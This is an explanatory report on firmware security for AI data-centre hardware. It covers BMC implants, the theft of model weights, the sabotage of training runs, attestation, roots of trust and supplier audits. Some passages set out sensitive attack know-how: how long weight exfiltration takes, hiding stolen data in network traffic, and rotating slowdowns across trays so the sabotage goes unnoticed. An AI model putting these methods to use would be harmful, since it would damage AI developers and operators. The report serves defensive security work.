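| The BMC's logs | Still there, so the next customer could read about the previous one |
| The BMC's root password | Unchanged |

The change was harmless, but an implant could have survived in the same way. Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM published a notice on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium released its research.

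According to *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), a copy of IBM's notice, an attacker could overwrite the BMC's firmware on some server models at IBM and other cloud providers, return the server and attack its next user. IBM said it would now reflash every BMC with factory firmware, erase the logs and generate new passwords before giving the server to another customer. SC Media quotes IBM as saying the reflashing includes BMCs that report up-to-date firmware.

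IBM rated the severity low, arguing that a BMC has little processing power and memory, that it had found no sign of malicious use, and that each customer's BMCs were on a private network. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium had the better argument about the consequences, since a BMC needs little computing power to control its host. IBM's private networks would make it harder for an attacker to move between customers, but they wouldn't protect the next customer from an implant left in the server.

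Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium claimed to still have unauthorised access to the machine on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported reflashing. IBM may not have reflashed that server yet. Reflashing must also bypass the firmware it replaces, because an implant in the BMC could fake the update, as iLOBleed did.

IBM's notice covers only one provider's practice in 2019, so a customer who rents GPUs elsewhere has to ask the provider how it cleans its servers. Reflashing only the BMC on a GB200 compute tray would replace a small part of the firmware, since NVIDIA's sample printout lists 33 firmware entries. A thorough provider would also have to clean the firmware on the GPUs, network cards, DPUs and drives, using a trusted image for each.

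The risk also depends on the type of customer. A developer that leases a whole cluster for years receives the machines once, while servers rented by the hour may change customers many times a year. An attacker who returns a server cannot choose who gets it next, so the method is better suited to criminals who would accept any victim than to spies who want a particular one.

Cloudborne was a laboratory-style demonstration on a commercial service, in which Eclypsium's own researchers altered the firmware. It showed that the reclamation process was inadequate, but IBM found no malicious use. In Eclypsium's 2025 podcast, Chase Snyder nevertheless called Cloudborne an "extremely real precedent" and described an adversary implanting a backdoor.

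### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard work on this harm. It lists 38 ways to steal an advanced model's weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. One of its nine categories is supply-chain attacks, which covers attacks through the services and equipment that an AI company uses. The list doesn't mention BMC firmware specifically, but an attack through a BMC could involve several of the 38 methods, such as exploiting unpatched flaws, cracking passwords and using stolen credentials.

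RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, physical access and what the strongest states can do. So RAND's feasibility scores are least certain for the attacks that matter most to hardware buyers.

One obstacle for a thief is the size of the weights. RAND points out that this makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. The time to move S bytes at a rate of r bits per second is

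t = 8S / r

At 1 Gbit/s, a common maximum speed for a BMC's network port, a thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy a trillion-parameter model of one terabyte. The same copy would take nine days at 10 Mbit/s and about three months at 1 Mbit/s. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times, with some loss of model quality.

IAPS lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as routes for stolen data to leave. A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) normally sends little traffic through its management network port, so a terabyte leaving that way should stand out, but only if someone is monitoring that network. A thief could instead hide the data in the much heavier traffic on the main network.

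RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, public cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and an early customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak involved firmware.

Harris and Harris make a much stronger claim. They report that insiders told them states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and they consider it almost certain that China has penetrated all the leading US laboratories. Their published report does not name a stolen model or explain how any theft happened, and parts of it are redacted, so outsiders cannot check their claims.

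There is no public case of model weights being stolen through firmware. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary crime, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Other routes are probably more common, since a thief who already has an employee's password doesn't need to go through a BMC.

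### Silent corruption of training

RAND's 2024 study covers theft but not the integrity of models. The simplest sabotage for a firmware attacker is to slow the work down. In most large training runs, all the GPUs must finish one step before any of them starts the next. If a BMC lowers the power limit of one tray so that it runs 10% slower, the other trays wait for it, and the whole run could take up to 10% longer. In a 1,000-tray job, the attacker would have altered 0.1% of the machines.

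Operators routinely look for slow machines and would probably replace that tray. An attacker with access to many BMCs could move the slowdown between trays so that it looked like a series of unrelated faults. Snyder suggested on Eclypsium's podcast that a loss of even 1 or 2% could ruin a data centre that competes on the hourly price of its GPUs. That seems exaggerated, but a small loss across a cluster worth billions would still be expensive.

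To plant a chosen behaviour in a model, an attacker would have to alter the training data or the program, most easily from the host's operating system. Random errors in the calculations would not be enough, because they tend to crash the run, show up in its measurements, or be absorbed by the training. The BMC would provide only the way in, and the attacker would then need the same knowledge of the developer's systems as any other intruder.

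National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might first copy a leading laboratory's work and then sabotage the laboratory's further development in a way China could deny. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is expert opinion, and no case of training sabotage through firmware is publicly known.

### Outage and physical damage

An attacker can stop a cluster without knowing much about its work. Malicious BMC firmware could disable each server until a technician manually rewrote its firmware chip. A cluster of 1,000 NVL72 racks has 18,000 compute trays. At half an hour each, repairs would take 9,000 hours, or about eight weeks for 20 technicians working eight hours a day, seven days a week. They would also need spare chips or programming devices, and a trustworthy firmware image.

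Identical firmware makes this kind of attack more effective because the same method works on every tray. Harris and Harris recommend that operators require several suppliers, including for firmware. In the rack example, this would make it much less likely that every machine fails at once, but more likely that a thief could break into at least one. An operator that cares most about protecting its model weights might therefore prefer one well-maintained product to several average ones.

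Harris and Harris say the Taiwanese firm ASPEED makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, and they expect China to target it. They offer no evidence that anyone has compromised the company. They want a simple American alternative that outsiders can audit, though a single new supplier would concentrate the same risk elsewhere.

An attacker could in principle use firmware to physically damage servers. Chen and Oswald destroyed server processors by commanding the voltage regulator through the BMC. Attacking the cooling is less certain to cause damage, because processors normally slow down or switch off when they overheat. Stopping the pumps would probably halt the rack without destroying it, unless the attacker had also disabled those protections.

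A state that wanted to wreck a data centre might choose a cheaper method than compromising firmware. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack on one key component could cost under $20,000, and the security lead at the $2 billion site estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The published version hides the method, which was apparently physical. But an attacker can launch a firmware attack from another country and may be able to pass the result off as a fault.

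### Security levels and hardware that takes years to replace

RAND defines five security levels, each designed to withstand a stronger class of attacker. It does not apply them to server firmware in detail, so the right-hand column below is a rough illustration:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | A hardware or firmware attack that such an attacker might attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A BMC on the internet with its factory password |
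| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A published BMC flaw that the owner has not patched |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A technician who installs altered firmware |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | An unpublished flaw in a supplier's firmware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | A subverted vendor, or components altered before delivery |

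RAND's measures for SL5 include completely isolated networks for storing weights, regular device inspections and formal verification of key hardware. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that meeting this standard would be "really hard".

Later work has widened the framework and tried to make it practical. RAND applied it to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design, and identified 44 ways to steal them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* divides the work ahead into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres for advanced AI as a separate class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place.

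The SL5 Task Force aims to turn the highest security level, SL5, into a usable standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has more than 50 participants, including staff from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Thiergart, one of its leaders, said in her talk *Security* (2025) that it aims to make SL5 possible for US laboratories within three years, which would be by mid-2028. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, included her SL5 proposal and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

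The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware. The flaws in server hardware support this choice. An operator can change a password or divide a network in weeks, but it cannot repair the boot ROM in a processor it already owns or add a missing root of trust to thousands of motherboards. Many of the racks that operators are installing in 2026 will probably still be in use in 2028, with whatever protections their makers built into them.

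## How a server proves which firmware it is running

An operator cannot add a root of trust to a motherboard later, so buyers need to know beforehand what the chip should do. NIST set out the requirements in Special Publication 800-193, which it released in May 2018 after a public draft. The draft, Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017), is organised around three duties:

1. Protect. The device accepts only genuine, authorised changes to its firmware and to the settings it depends on.
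2. Detect. The device notices when its firmware or settings have become corrupt.
3. Recover. The device restores a good copy, either automatically or on an administrator's order.

Regenscheid asks for all three because protection may be imperfect, or impractical on some devices. On Supermicro's BMCs, for example, forged images got past the update check, but a start-up check that covered the whole image could still have caught them.

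The draft separates authentic updates from authorised ones. An update is authentic if it comes from the maker, which a signature can establish, and authorised if the owner permits it. An old version with a known flaw is authentic but unwanted, so the draft suggests that returning to older firmware might require a person at the machine. A remote console, or anything else that malware could imitate, does not count. In a cluster of 1,000 NVL72 racks, undoing one bad update under this rule would mean visiting 18,000 compute trays.

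Some parts are too simple to carry out these duties, so the draft lets a more capable device perform them instead, as long as that device meets the guidelines. A whole machine counts as resilient only if every part it needs to start and run is resilient.

SP 800-193 is guidance, and a vendor's reference to it does not show that anyone has tested the product. Supermicro lists SP 800-193 and rollback protection among the features of its X12, X13 and X14 generations, but notes that certain features may not apply to all products. Binarly got boards from two of those generations to accept forged firmware images.

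### Roots of trust in silicon

Regenscheid describes a root of trust as an element that people have to trust because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Makers protect its code either by fixing it permanently in the chip or by verifying every change. Fixed code is safer against intruders, but a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip, as with AMD's Milan processors.

Google's Titan chip is the best documented example. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Google fits it to servers, network equipment and other devices in its data centres. The chip sits on the connection between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's firmware. When the machine powers on:

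1. Titan holds the processor in reset while Titan's own permanent code runs.
2. Titan tests its memory and checks the signature on its own firmware.
3. Titan checks the signature on the processor's firmware, and blocks the processor from reading the flash chip until the check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts.

Titan repeats the signature check at every firmware update. The same arrangement can protect a BMC or an AI accelerator. Google Cloud points out that it also provides a backup if a processor's own microcode check is faulty, as AMD's was.

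A root of trust also needs an identity that nobody can copy, which Google creates at the factory. Each new Titan chip generates a secret, burns it into its own fuses and derives a key pair from it. Another Titan chip, inside a tamper-evident casing, signs a record containing the new chip's public key, and Google stores the record in its database. This happens in an unstaffed room monitored by cameras. When a server later joins Google's network, Google can look up the chip's key, so a substitute chip from elsewhere would fail the check.

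The main designs differ in what they check and in who can examine them:

| Design | What it checks | Who can inspect it | Where it ships in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Titan | Firmware of the processor, BMC or accelerator beside it | Google | Google's own data centre equipment |
| Microsoft Cerberus | Firmware in the motherboard's flash chips | Anyone can read the specification and the firmware code | Microsoft's Azure servers |
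| AWS Nitro | Firmware of the server and of AWS's own cards; access to the flash chips | AWS, and reviewers it invites | AWS's own servers |
| Caliptra | Firmware of the larger chip that contains it | Anyone can read the hardware design and the firmware code | Azure servers |
| OpenTitan | Firmware of the device that contains it | Anyone can read the hardware design and the firmware code | Chromebooks; Google planned to add its data centres during 2026 |
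| NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips | Firmware of the processors and controllers beside them | NVIDIA | NVL72 racks |

Cerberus, like Titan, is a separate chip on the board. Microsoft contributed the design to the Open Compute Project. TianoCore, the project behind EDK II, uses Cerberus in *Looking Forward* as the example of a platform root of trust, which authenticates the machine's firmware and may also collect measurements from other devices.

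AWS says its Nitro chips control access to the server's firmware storage, so software on the main processor cannot alter the firmware. An AWS feature called Nitro Enclaves produces a signed document about the customer's isolated program when it launches, according to the documentation of Phala, a company that sells confidential computing services. The document does not let the customer check the server's BMC.

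Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers build into a larger chip. Its founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, intended it for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. They settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so none of them can decide alone (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). The clearest public case of its use is Azure, whose server design includes Caliptra (Microsoft, 2025). TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay* gives the version as 2.0. Although AMD and NVIDIA helped found the project, a particular processor or GPU may not contain Caliptra, so buyers have to ask about the exact model.

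OpenTitan took longer to reach products. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported in March that Chromebooks containing the first chip were on sale and that Google expected to install the chip in its data centres later that year. Nuvoton, which also makes BMC chips, manufactures the chip. According to OpenTitan, the chip designer Rivos has produced a root of trust based on a version of OpenTitan that fits inside a larger chip.

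Outsiders have used OpenTitan's open design to test its security. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory tests of the chips under a strong attack model. The designers hardened the chips in response. But a buyer who reads the published design still cannot easily tell whether the chip in a given server follows it. Google says anyone may manufacture the chip, though only a large company or a state could realistically do so.

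### Measured boot

A signature check ends in a yes or a no, and malicious firmware can lie about the answer. Measured boot leaves a record that later firmware cannot erase. Before a program runs, the previous one calculates its hash, called a measurement, and sends it to a protected register. The register is often in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice to this register. It can only extend the register, which works like this:

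new register = hash(old register, measurement)

A toy "hash" makes the effect easy to check by hand. It multiplies the old register value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0, and the server loads three components in each run. In the second run, an attacker has replaced the bootloader.

| Component | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement with altered bootloader | Register |
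|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 285 | 529 | 731 | 975 |
| Operating system kernel | 903 | 476 | 903 | 978 |

The kernel is the same in both runs, but the final value changes from 476 to 978 because each step depends on the one before. The order also matters, since loading the genuine kernel before the genuine bootloader would give 724.

The altered bootloader cannot remove its own measurement, because the UEFI firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. In the toy version, the bootloader could restore the expected value by extending the register once more with 290. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice.

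The method works only if the root of trust measures the first program. If the attacker had altered the UEFI firmware instead, and nothing had measured it, that firmware could have reported 285 for any bootloader.

A changed register value does not show which component changed, so the server also keeps a log of the individual measurements. Whoever checks the log recalculates the value from its entries and compares the result with the register. The log does not need protection of its own, because a false entry would produce a value that doesn't match.

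Measured boot covers only what the server loaded. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running BMC without changing its flash chip does not change any measurement. Designers also tend to leave settings that change in normal use out of the measurements. An attack using the flaw Moore reported, which lets an attacker hide code in a backup of the BMC's settings, could therefore go undetected even on a server with good measurements.

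### An attestation exchange

The record is useful only if it reaches somebody outside the server in a form the server cannot fake. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* separates the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the relying party, which controls something the machine needs. The exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The root of trust puts that number and its register values into a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
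3. The verifier follows the certificate chain. The chip's certificate carries the signature of another key, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts.
4. The verifier compares the measurements and version numbers with reference values, which are the values it expects from approved firmware.
5. The relying party decides. If the result satisfies its policy, it might admit the server to the network or release the key that decrypts a model's weights.

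The random number prevents a compromised server from reusing a report it saved before the compromise. The certificate chain prevents an attacker from signing a false report with their own key. On AMD's server processors, the verifier gets the certificates from an AMD service, and the chain ends at AMD's root key. Shen and Qin explain that the owner of a virtual machine can verify the report before giving the machine any secrets.

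A valid signature proves that a genuine chip produced the report, but not that the chip is in the server being checked. A dishonest operator could pass the challenge to an unmodified machine and return its answer. Google's database of Titan keys helps prevent this by tying each key to known equipment. A verifier that accepts any chip with a certificate from the right maker lacks this protection.

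Attestation does not stop malicious firmware from running. A server that fails the comparison keeps working unless the relying party withholds something it needs, such as a key or credential. This is a reason to withhold one instead of only reporting the failure on a dashboard, although a fault in the verifier could then keep healthy servers out of service.

### Cards inside the server

A TPM on the motherboard records what the main processor loads. Network cards, GPUs and drives load firmware of their own, and SPDM extends attestation to them. One device, usually the BMC or the UEFI firmware, asks the questions and the card answers:

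1. The two sides agree on a version of the protocol, the features they both support and the cryptographic algorithms.
2. The card sends its certificates.
3. The requester sends a random number, and the card signs it together with a record of the conversation so far.
4. The card reports measurements of its firmware, also signed.
5. The two sides can then agree on a key and encrypt the rest of their traffic.

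In *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) added SPDM device authentication to UEFI firmware based on EDK II. They point out that earlier implementations run in the operating system, which leaves the start-up period unprotected. Their firmware authenticates each PCIe and USB device as it finds it, and each device also authenticates the firmware. The firmware extends the TPM's registers with the results and does not set up a device that fails.

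The experiment covered four situations in an emulated computer. The computer started normally with approved devices, but did not run when its firmware had been altered or signed with the wrong key. In the fourth test, the certificate that the firmware expected from the devices was changed, and the firmware rejected them all. These included the drive, so the computer could not load its operating system. All the emulated devices shared one certificate, so the test does not show how the system would handle a single bad card among good ones.

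To measure the cost, de Freitas and colleagues started the system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it. After they removed outliers, the averages were:

| | Without SPDM | With SPDM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions | 10.2 billion | 11.5 billion | 13% |
| Processor cycles | 12.4 billion | 13.4 billion | 8% |
| Time at 3.2 GHz | 3.9 s | 4.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Time at 1.55 GHz | 8.0 s | 8.6 s | 0.6 s |

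Cycle counts varied between starts by three to four billion, more than the difference between the averages, but with so many runs that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An extra half-second is trivial for a server that restarts a few times a year. But the delay on real machines would probably be longer, because the measurements include the main processor's work but not the time a small chip on a network card would need to produce its signatures. De Freitas and colleagues plan to repeat the measurements on hardware.

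The design has two security limits. The operating system has no information about the earlier checks, so it could later switch on a device that the firmware had refused. Also, anyone with the private key that signs device certificates can make a malicious card look approved, so the protection depends on the card maker keeping that key secure.

With SPDM, one server can produce many reports. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that many of Google's machines have several roots of trust, each measuring one part. The verifier needs to identify which parts belong to the same machine and get a report from each. An attacker with an altered card would prefer that it send no report, so the verifier should treat a missing report as a failure.

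### Confidential computing and GPUs

Attestation is also the basis of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the software that manages the server from reading or changing it. Shen and Qin describe the usual assumption that the host's administrator, hypervisor and UEFI firmware may all be malicious. The customer trusts the processor and its maker, and uses attestation to confirm that the protection is on.

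NVIDIA added a similar mode to its H100 GPU and later models. The GPU proves its identity with a certificate from NVIDIA, sets up an encrypted session with its driver through SPDM, and blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that other devices can normally read a GPU's memory directly, and that the confidential mode blocks this. An intruder who controls the BMC or the host would find the following:

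| What the intruder tries | Ordinary server | Confidential mode on CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer's data in main memory by DMA | Readable data | Encrypted data, or no access |
| Reading model weights in GPU memory | Possible from the host's operating system | Blocked |
| Recording traffic between CPU and GPU | Readable data | Encrypted data |
| Observing when and how much the machine works | Possible | Possible |
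| Cutting the power or lowering its limit | Possible | Possible |

Confidential computing therefore protects against theft through firmware much better than against sabotage. The protection also varies by hardware model. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack to extend it across CPUs, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, so a customer who rents an older rack cannot assume the same coverage.

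The security company CENSUS tested the combination on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. It verified the processor through a service run by Intel and the GPU through one run by NVIDIA, so the customer's evidence about each chip came from the company that made it.

### What the memory-bus attacks showed

Confidential computing has always promised less against people who can open the server. Shen and Qin note that its standard security model generally excludes physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three physical attacks that needed only cheap equipment:

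| Attack | Memory type | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | A circuit board costing about $50, between the memory module and its socket, redirects some accesses | Reads and writes memory protected by Intel's SGX; defeats attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted memory traffic, using second-hand equipment for under $1,000 | Recovers an Intel machine's attestation key |
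| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted memory traffic, also for under $1,000 | Recovers attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD machines |

All three exploited the same design decision. To encrypt large memories without slowing the processor, Intel and AMD use a method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and they do not check whether an old copy has replaced a newer one. An attacker who watches the memory connection can therefore recognise repeated values, and one who can redirect it can put old data back.

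Battering RAM also gets around an earlier fix. In December 2024 AMD published a bulletin, which Supermicro summarises, about memory modules that report a larger capacity than they have, so that two addresses lead to the same location. Server firmware can check for this when the machine starts, but the Battering RAM board behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting memory accesses afterwards.

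Stolen attestation keys put more at risk than one machine's data. A remote customer relies on the signature alone to check a report, so an operator with a stolen key can sign a report describing a protected machine and run the customer's work on an unprotected one. The attacker could get the key by buying a processor of the same type and attacking it on a workbench, without breaking into a data centre. TEE.fail shows that stolen keys can also be used this way to bypass the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs without attacking the GPUs' memory.

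Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products withstand attacks on the memory connection. Their documents are consistent with this, but some customers had read "even the operator cannot see your data" more broadly. The attacks change little for a customer who fears a compromised BMC, because a BMC cannot insert a circuit board. A customer who fears the operator, its technicians or the government of the country where the servers are cannot rely on attestation alone. That customer also needs the racks to be locked and monitored, and needs to know which individual machines should be signing.

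### Five tests

The five cases below show what an owner can learn from an attestation report, assuming that the root of trust measures the component and the verifier has a reference value for it.

| Case | Does attestation catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged image | Yes | The hash differs from every approved one |
| Genuine image with a known flaw | Only if the policy rejects that version | The report is accurate, and the version is real |
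| Malicious image signed by the vendor | Usually not | The vendor's reference value matches it |
| Added component | Sometimes | The component may have no identity and nothing to report |
| Flaw in the root of trust | No | The attacker can sign false reports with the genuine key |

Measurement by a separate chip is most clearly useful against forged images. The Supermicro bypasses worked because the BMC hashed the wrong bytes, and a separate chip that hashed the whole image would have obtained a different value. But a measurement that covered only the start-up code, like the start-up check on the X13SEM-F, would have missed Ivanov's altered kernel. An infected BMC that measures itself can report a false measurement, just as iLOBleed displayed a false version number.

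Whether a verifier accepts genuine but vulnerable firmware depends on its rules. The best designs make the firmware version hard to falsify. According to Google Cloud, Titan's firmware carries a security version number that Google raises with each fix, and the hardware can prove that number even if earlier firmware had flaws. A verifier can then reject firmware whose number is below a required minimum. It cannot reject firmware for a flaw that nobody has reported, and nearly all the BMC flaws of 2026 were unreported until Moore looked for them.

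A malicious update signed with the vendor's key normally passes attestation, unless the owner approves each new hash only after an independent check. Attestation still records which machines ran the update, which would help the owner find them once somebody discovers the problem.

SPDM should expose a counterfeit network card, because the counterfeit lacks a private key with a valid certificate. A chip soldered onto a connection does not take part in SPDM, so whether it is detected depends on its position. Titan blocks firmware that the chip alters between the flash chip and Titan, but it cannot detect changes made between Titan and the processor, because it hashes only the genuine code. Google Cloud acknowledges a similar weakness in ordinary TPMs, whose traffic an added chip can intercept, and says that newer Google machines counter it by building the root of trust into the larger chip.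 This protection is the strongest argument for Caliptra over a separate chip.

Attestation gives false confidence when the root of trust fails. MilanLaunchy and BadFuse let an attacker forge reports for any firmware version. A verifier cannot tell these from real ones, so its only safe response is to reject the whole processor generation. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker with physical access can disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds on a device without protection against this. Version-bound keys let owners recover from a flaw in firmware that the maker can replace, but if the flaw is in permanent code or exposes the chip's basic secret, they must replace the hardware.

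### Gaps in practice

The most common obstacle is a missing reference value. A verifier needs the expected hash of every version of every component, for the exact model and sometimes the exact configuration. An NVL72 rack has about 800 firmware entries. If a supplier releases an update but forgets to publish the value for one part of the compute tray, a cluster of 1,000 racks with 18 trays each reports 18,000 mismatches on the day the update is installed. The operator will be tempted to ignore mismatches for that part on every rack, and an attacker could then change its firmware without being noticed.

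Standard formats exist for publishing expected measurements, but engineers do not always use them. *gce tcb verifier* describes a system for signing the expected measurements of Google Cloud's virtual machines. Deeglaze, the engineer who built it, considered the Trusted Computing Group's format but decided against it. Deeglaze also wanted to sign the values offline in a secure room, but that would have taken too much time. Instead, the root key is kept in a protected cloud service, and cheaper software keys do the daily signing. This compromise is sensible for a system that changes often, but a tenant who relies on the values also relies on the security of the signing service.

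Many power supplies, voltage regulators and simple logic chips cannot report which firmware they are running, because they have no identity key and do not support SPDM. Supermicro listed SPDM management as a feature planned for the end of 2024, so its older servers may lack it. An attestation result that shows every component as healthy normally covers only the components that can report. An owner should ask for a list of those that cannot, and check which of them an attacker could use to reach the BMC.

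The evidence also comes from the companies being checked. A GPU's maker issues its certificate, signs its firmware and publishes the expected hash, and may run the service that compares this hash with the one the GPU reports. NIST's published method for checking that a computer's parts are genuine depends on vendors too, because it uses information that NIST expects them to store in each device. An attacker who breaches a vendor may be able to alter several parts of the check at once.

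Large operators can reduce their dependence on hardware makers by maintaining their own reference values. Google Cloud does this for its attestation service, though it still collects certificates from the makers. Its customers then depend on Google as well as the makers. Outsiders can rarely check the values by rebuilding the firmware, because accelerator firmware is generally proprietary. Attestation can therefore show that a GPU cluster is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but operators still have to trust NVIDIA that the release is safe.

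## Choosing suppliers and checking hardware on arrival

Even with attestation, operators depend on their hardware makers, and they have the most influence over a maker before signing a contract. At that point they can ask what is inside a server, who has examined its firmware, and what control they will have over the machine afterwards. When the hardware arrives, they can check it before connecting any of it to the management network.

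### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the programs and libraries in a product. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a similar list of its chips and other parts.

An SBOM mainly helps an owner identify which machines a new flaw affects. The owner of an HPE Cray XD670, for example, could not tell from the brand that its BMC ran AMI's MegaRAC code. With an SBOM for each server, the owner could have searched for MegaRAC on the day Eclypsium described CVE-2024-54085.

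Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a product's software, are hard to get. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. One participant described vendors who claimed they could not produce an SBOM, supplied only part of one, or said they used open-source software without naming it. The vendors argued that agencies could not force them to provide a full list without a direct government requirement. Another participant had succeeded by using their agency's size as leverage, which smaller buyers cannot do.

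The SBOMs that vendors do supply vary in quality. According to Hamer and colleagues, different tools produce different SBOMs for the same software, and the SBOM for one component often omits the code that component depends on. One participant asks vendors for source code and generates the SBOM from it, but few firmware customers could demand that. Even a complete SBOM is only the vendor's own account and would not list an implant.

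CISA published a suggested format for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) in 2023. A buyer can compare an HBOM with the parts found on arrival, or search it for chips from companies that the law excludes.

### Firmware audits

Cloud companies used to arrange their own reviews of the devices they bought, and Microsoft notes that each review usually gave assurance only to the company that arranged it. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, with Microsoft and Google, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) so that one review could serve every buyer. The programme started with three approved auditors, Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. ivision (2026), one of the newer auditors, reports that there were ten by June 2026.

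The device's vendor hires the auditor. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process:

1. The auditor checks the vendor's threat model, which sets out the attacks the device should withstand, or writes one from the design documents.
2. The auditor reviews the device. Scope 1 covers flaws in its code, Scope 2 adds the boundaries between its components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks.
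3. The vendor receives a detailed private report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest.
4. The vendor decides whether to publish a short report.

According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the short report is a signed file that identifies the device and its exact firmware version by hash and scores each finding's severity. It omits details such as the names of the faulty functions.

Buyers can easily misread the label "S.A.F.E. Approved", because its reviews have no pass or fail result. A vendor can publish a report that lists unfixed flaws, or withhold one with embarrassing results. A missing report may therefore mean that nobody has audited the product or that the vendor is keeping the result private. IOActive says that vendors can show unpublished findings to their cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement, but a buyer of 50 servers is unlikely to get that access.

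There is no widely quoted total for the number of products covered. Coverage of server management firmware was thin when AMI (2025) described itself as the only independent firmware supplier with approvals. It had two, for the Community Editions of its UEFI firmware (Aptio) and its BMC firmware (MegaRAC). AMI publishes those editions as open source, and the reports do not cover the versions that server makers license and modify. A buyer therefore has to look for a report on the exact product and version it is about to receive.

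Audits do find flaws. Kondziela and colleagues found that unclear boundaries between one device's main system and a new isolated environment could let one attack the other. They also disturbed a device's main chip and soon showed that this could plausibly defeat its start-up checks. Reviewing one version reveals little about the next, so vendors are supposed to submit the changes in each release for a shorter review. IOActive, which sells these follow-up reviews, forecasts that they will need 75–90% less code review. From January 2027 the programme will require auditors to use AI-assisted review alongside their own.

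S.A.F.E. had no list of required device features until January 2026, when the Open Compute Project added one called S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes an auditor's service, lists some of S.O.L.I.D.'s requirements, including rollback protection, a dedicated root of trust in servers, and firmware measurements that other machines can request through SPDM. Memory modules must protect the chip that reports their capacity, which would block the false-capacity attack that AMD described in 2024. If a device lacks a required feature, the auditor records whether the device is secure without it. A small buyer can copy these requirements into a purchase order instead of writing its own.

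Most servers trust Microsoft's signature on start-up code from other companies, such as the code on a network card. Microsoft announced that from October 2025, companies submitting such code for signing must undergo an independent security audit every year (Pratishtha, 2025, *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*). This requirement covers products whose buyers never asked for an audit, but it doesn't cover BMC firmware, which Microsoft doesn't sign.

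### Deadlines, keys and the right to change the firmware

A patch deadline does little good if the contract starts counting too late. Lenovo released its fix for CVE-2024-54085 exactly 30 days after Eclypsium published the flaw, but 37 days after AMI's patch, so it would have met a 30-day deadline only if the contract counted from publication. Buyers should prefer the earlier start date, since a supplier's patch can itself show attackers where the flaw is.

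Buyers can also ask whether the vendor uses a separate signing key for each product line. If one key signs every product, a single theft endangers all of them, and replacing the key disrupts every customer. Separate keys limit both problems, but not if the vendor stores them all in the same place, as in the MSI leak, which exposed image-signing keys for 57 products at once.

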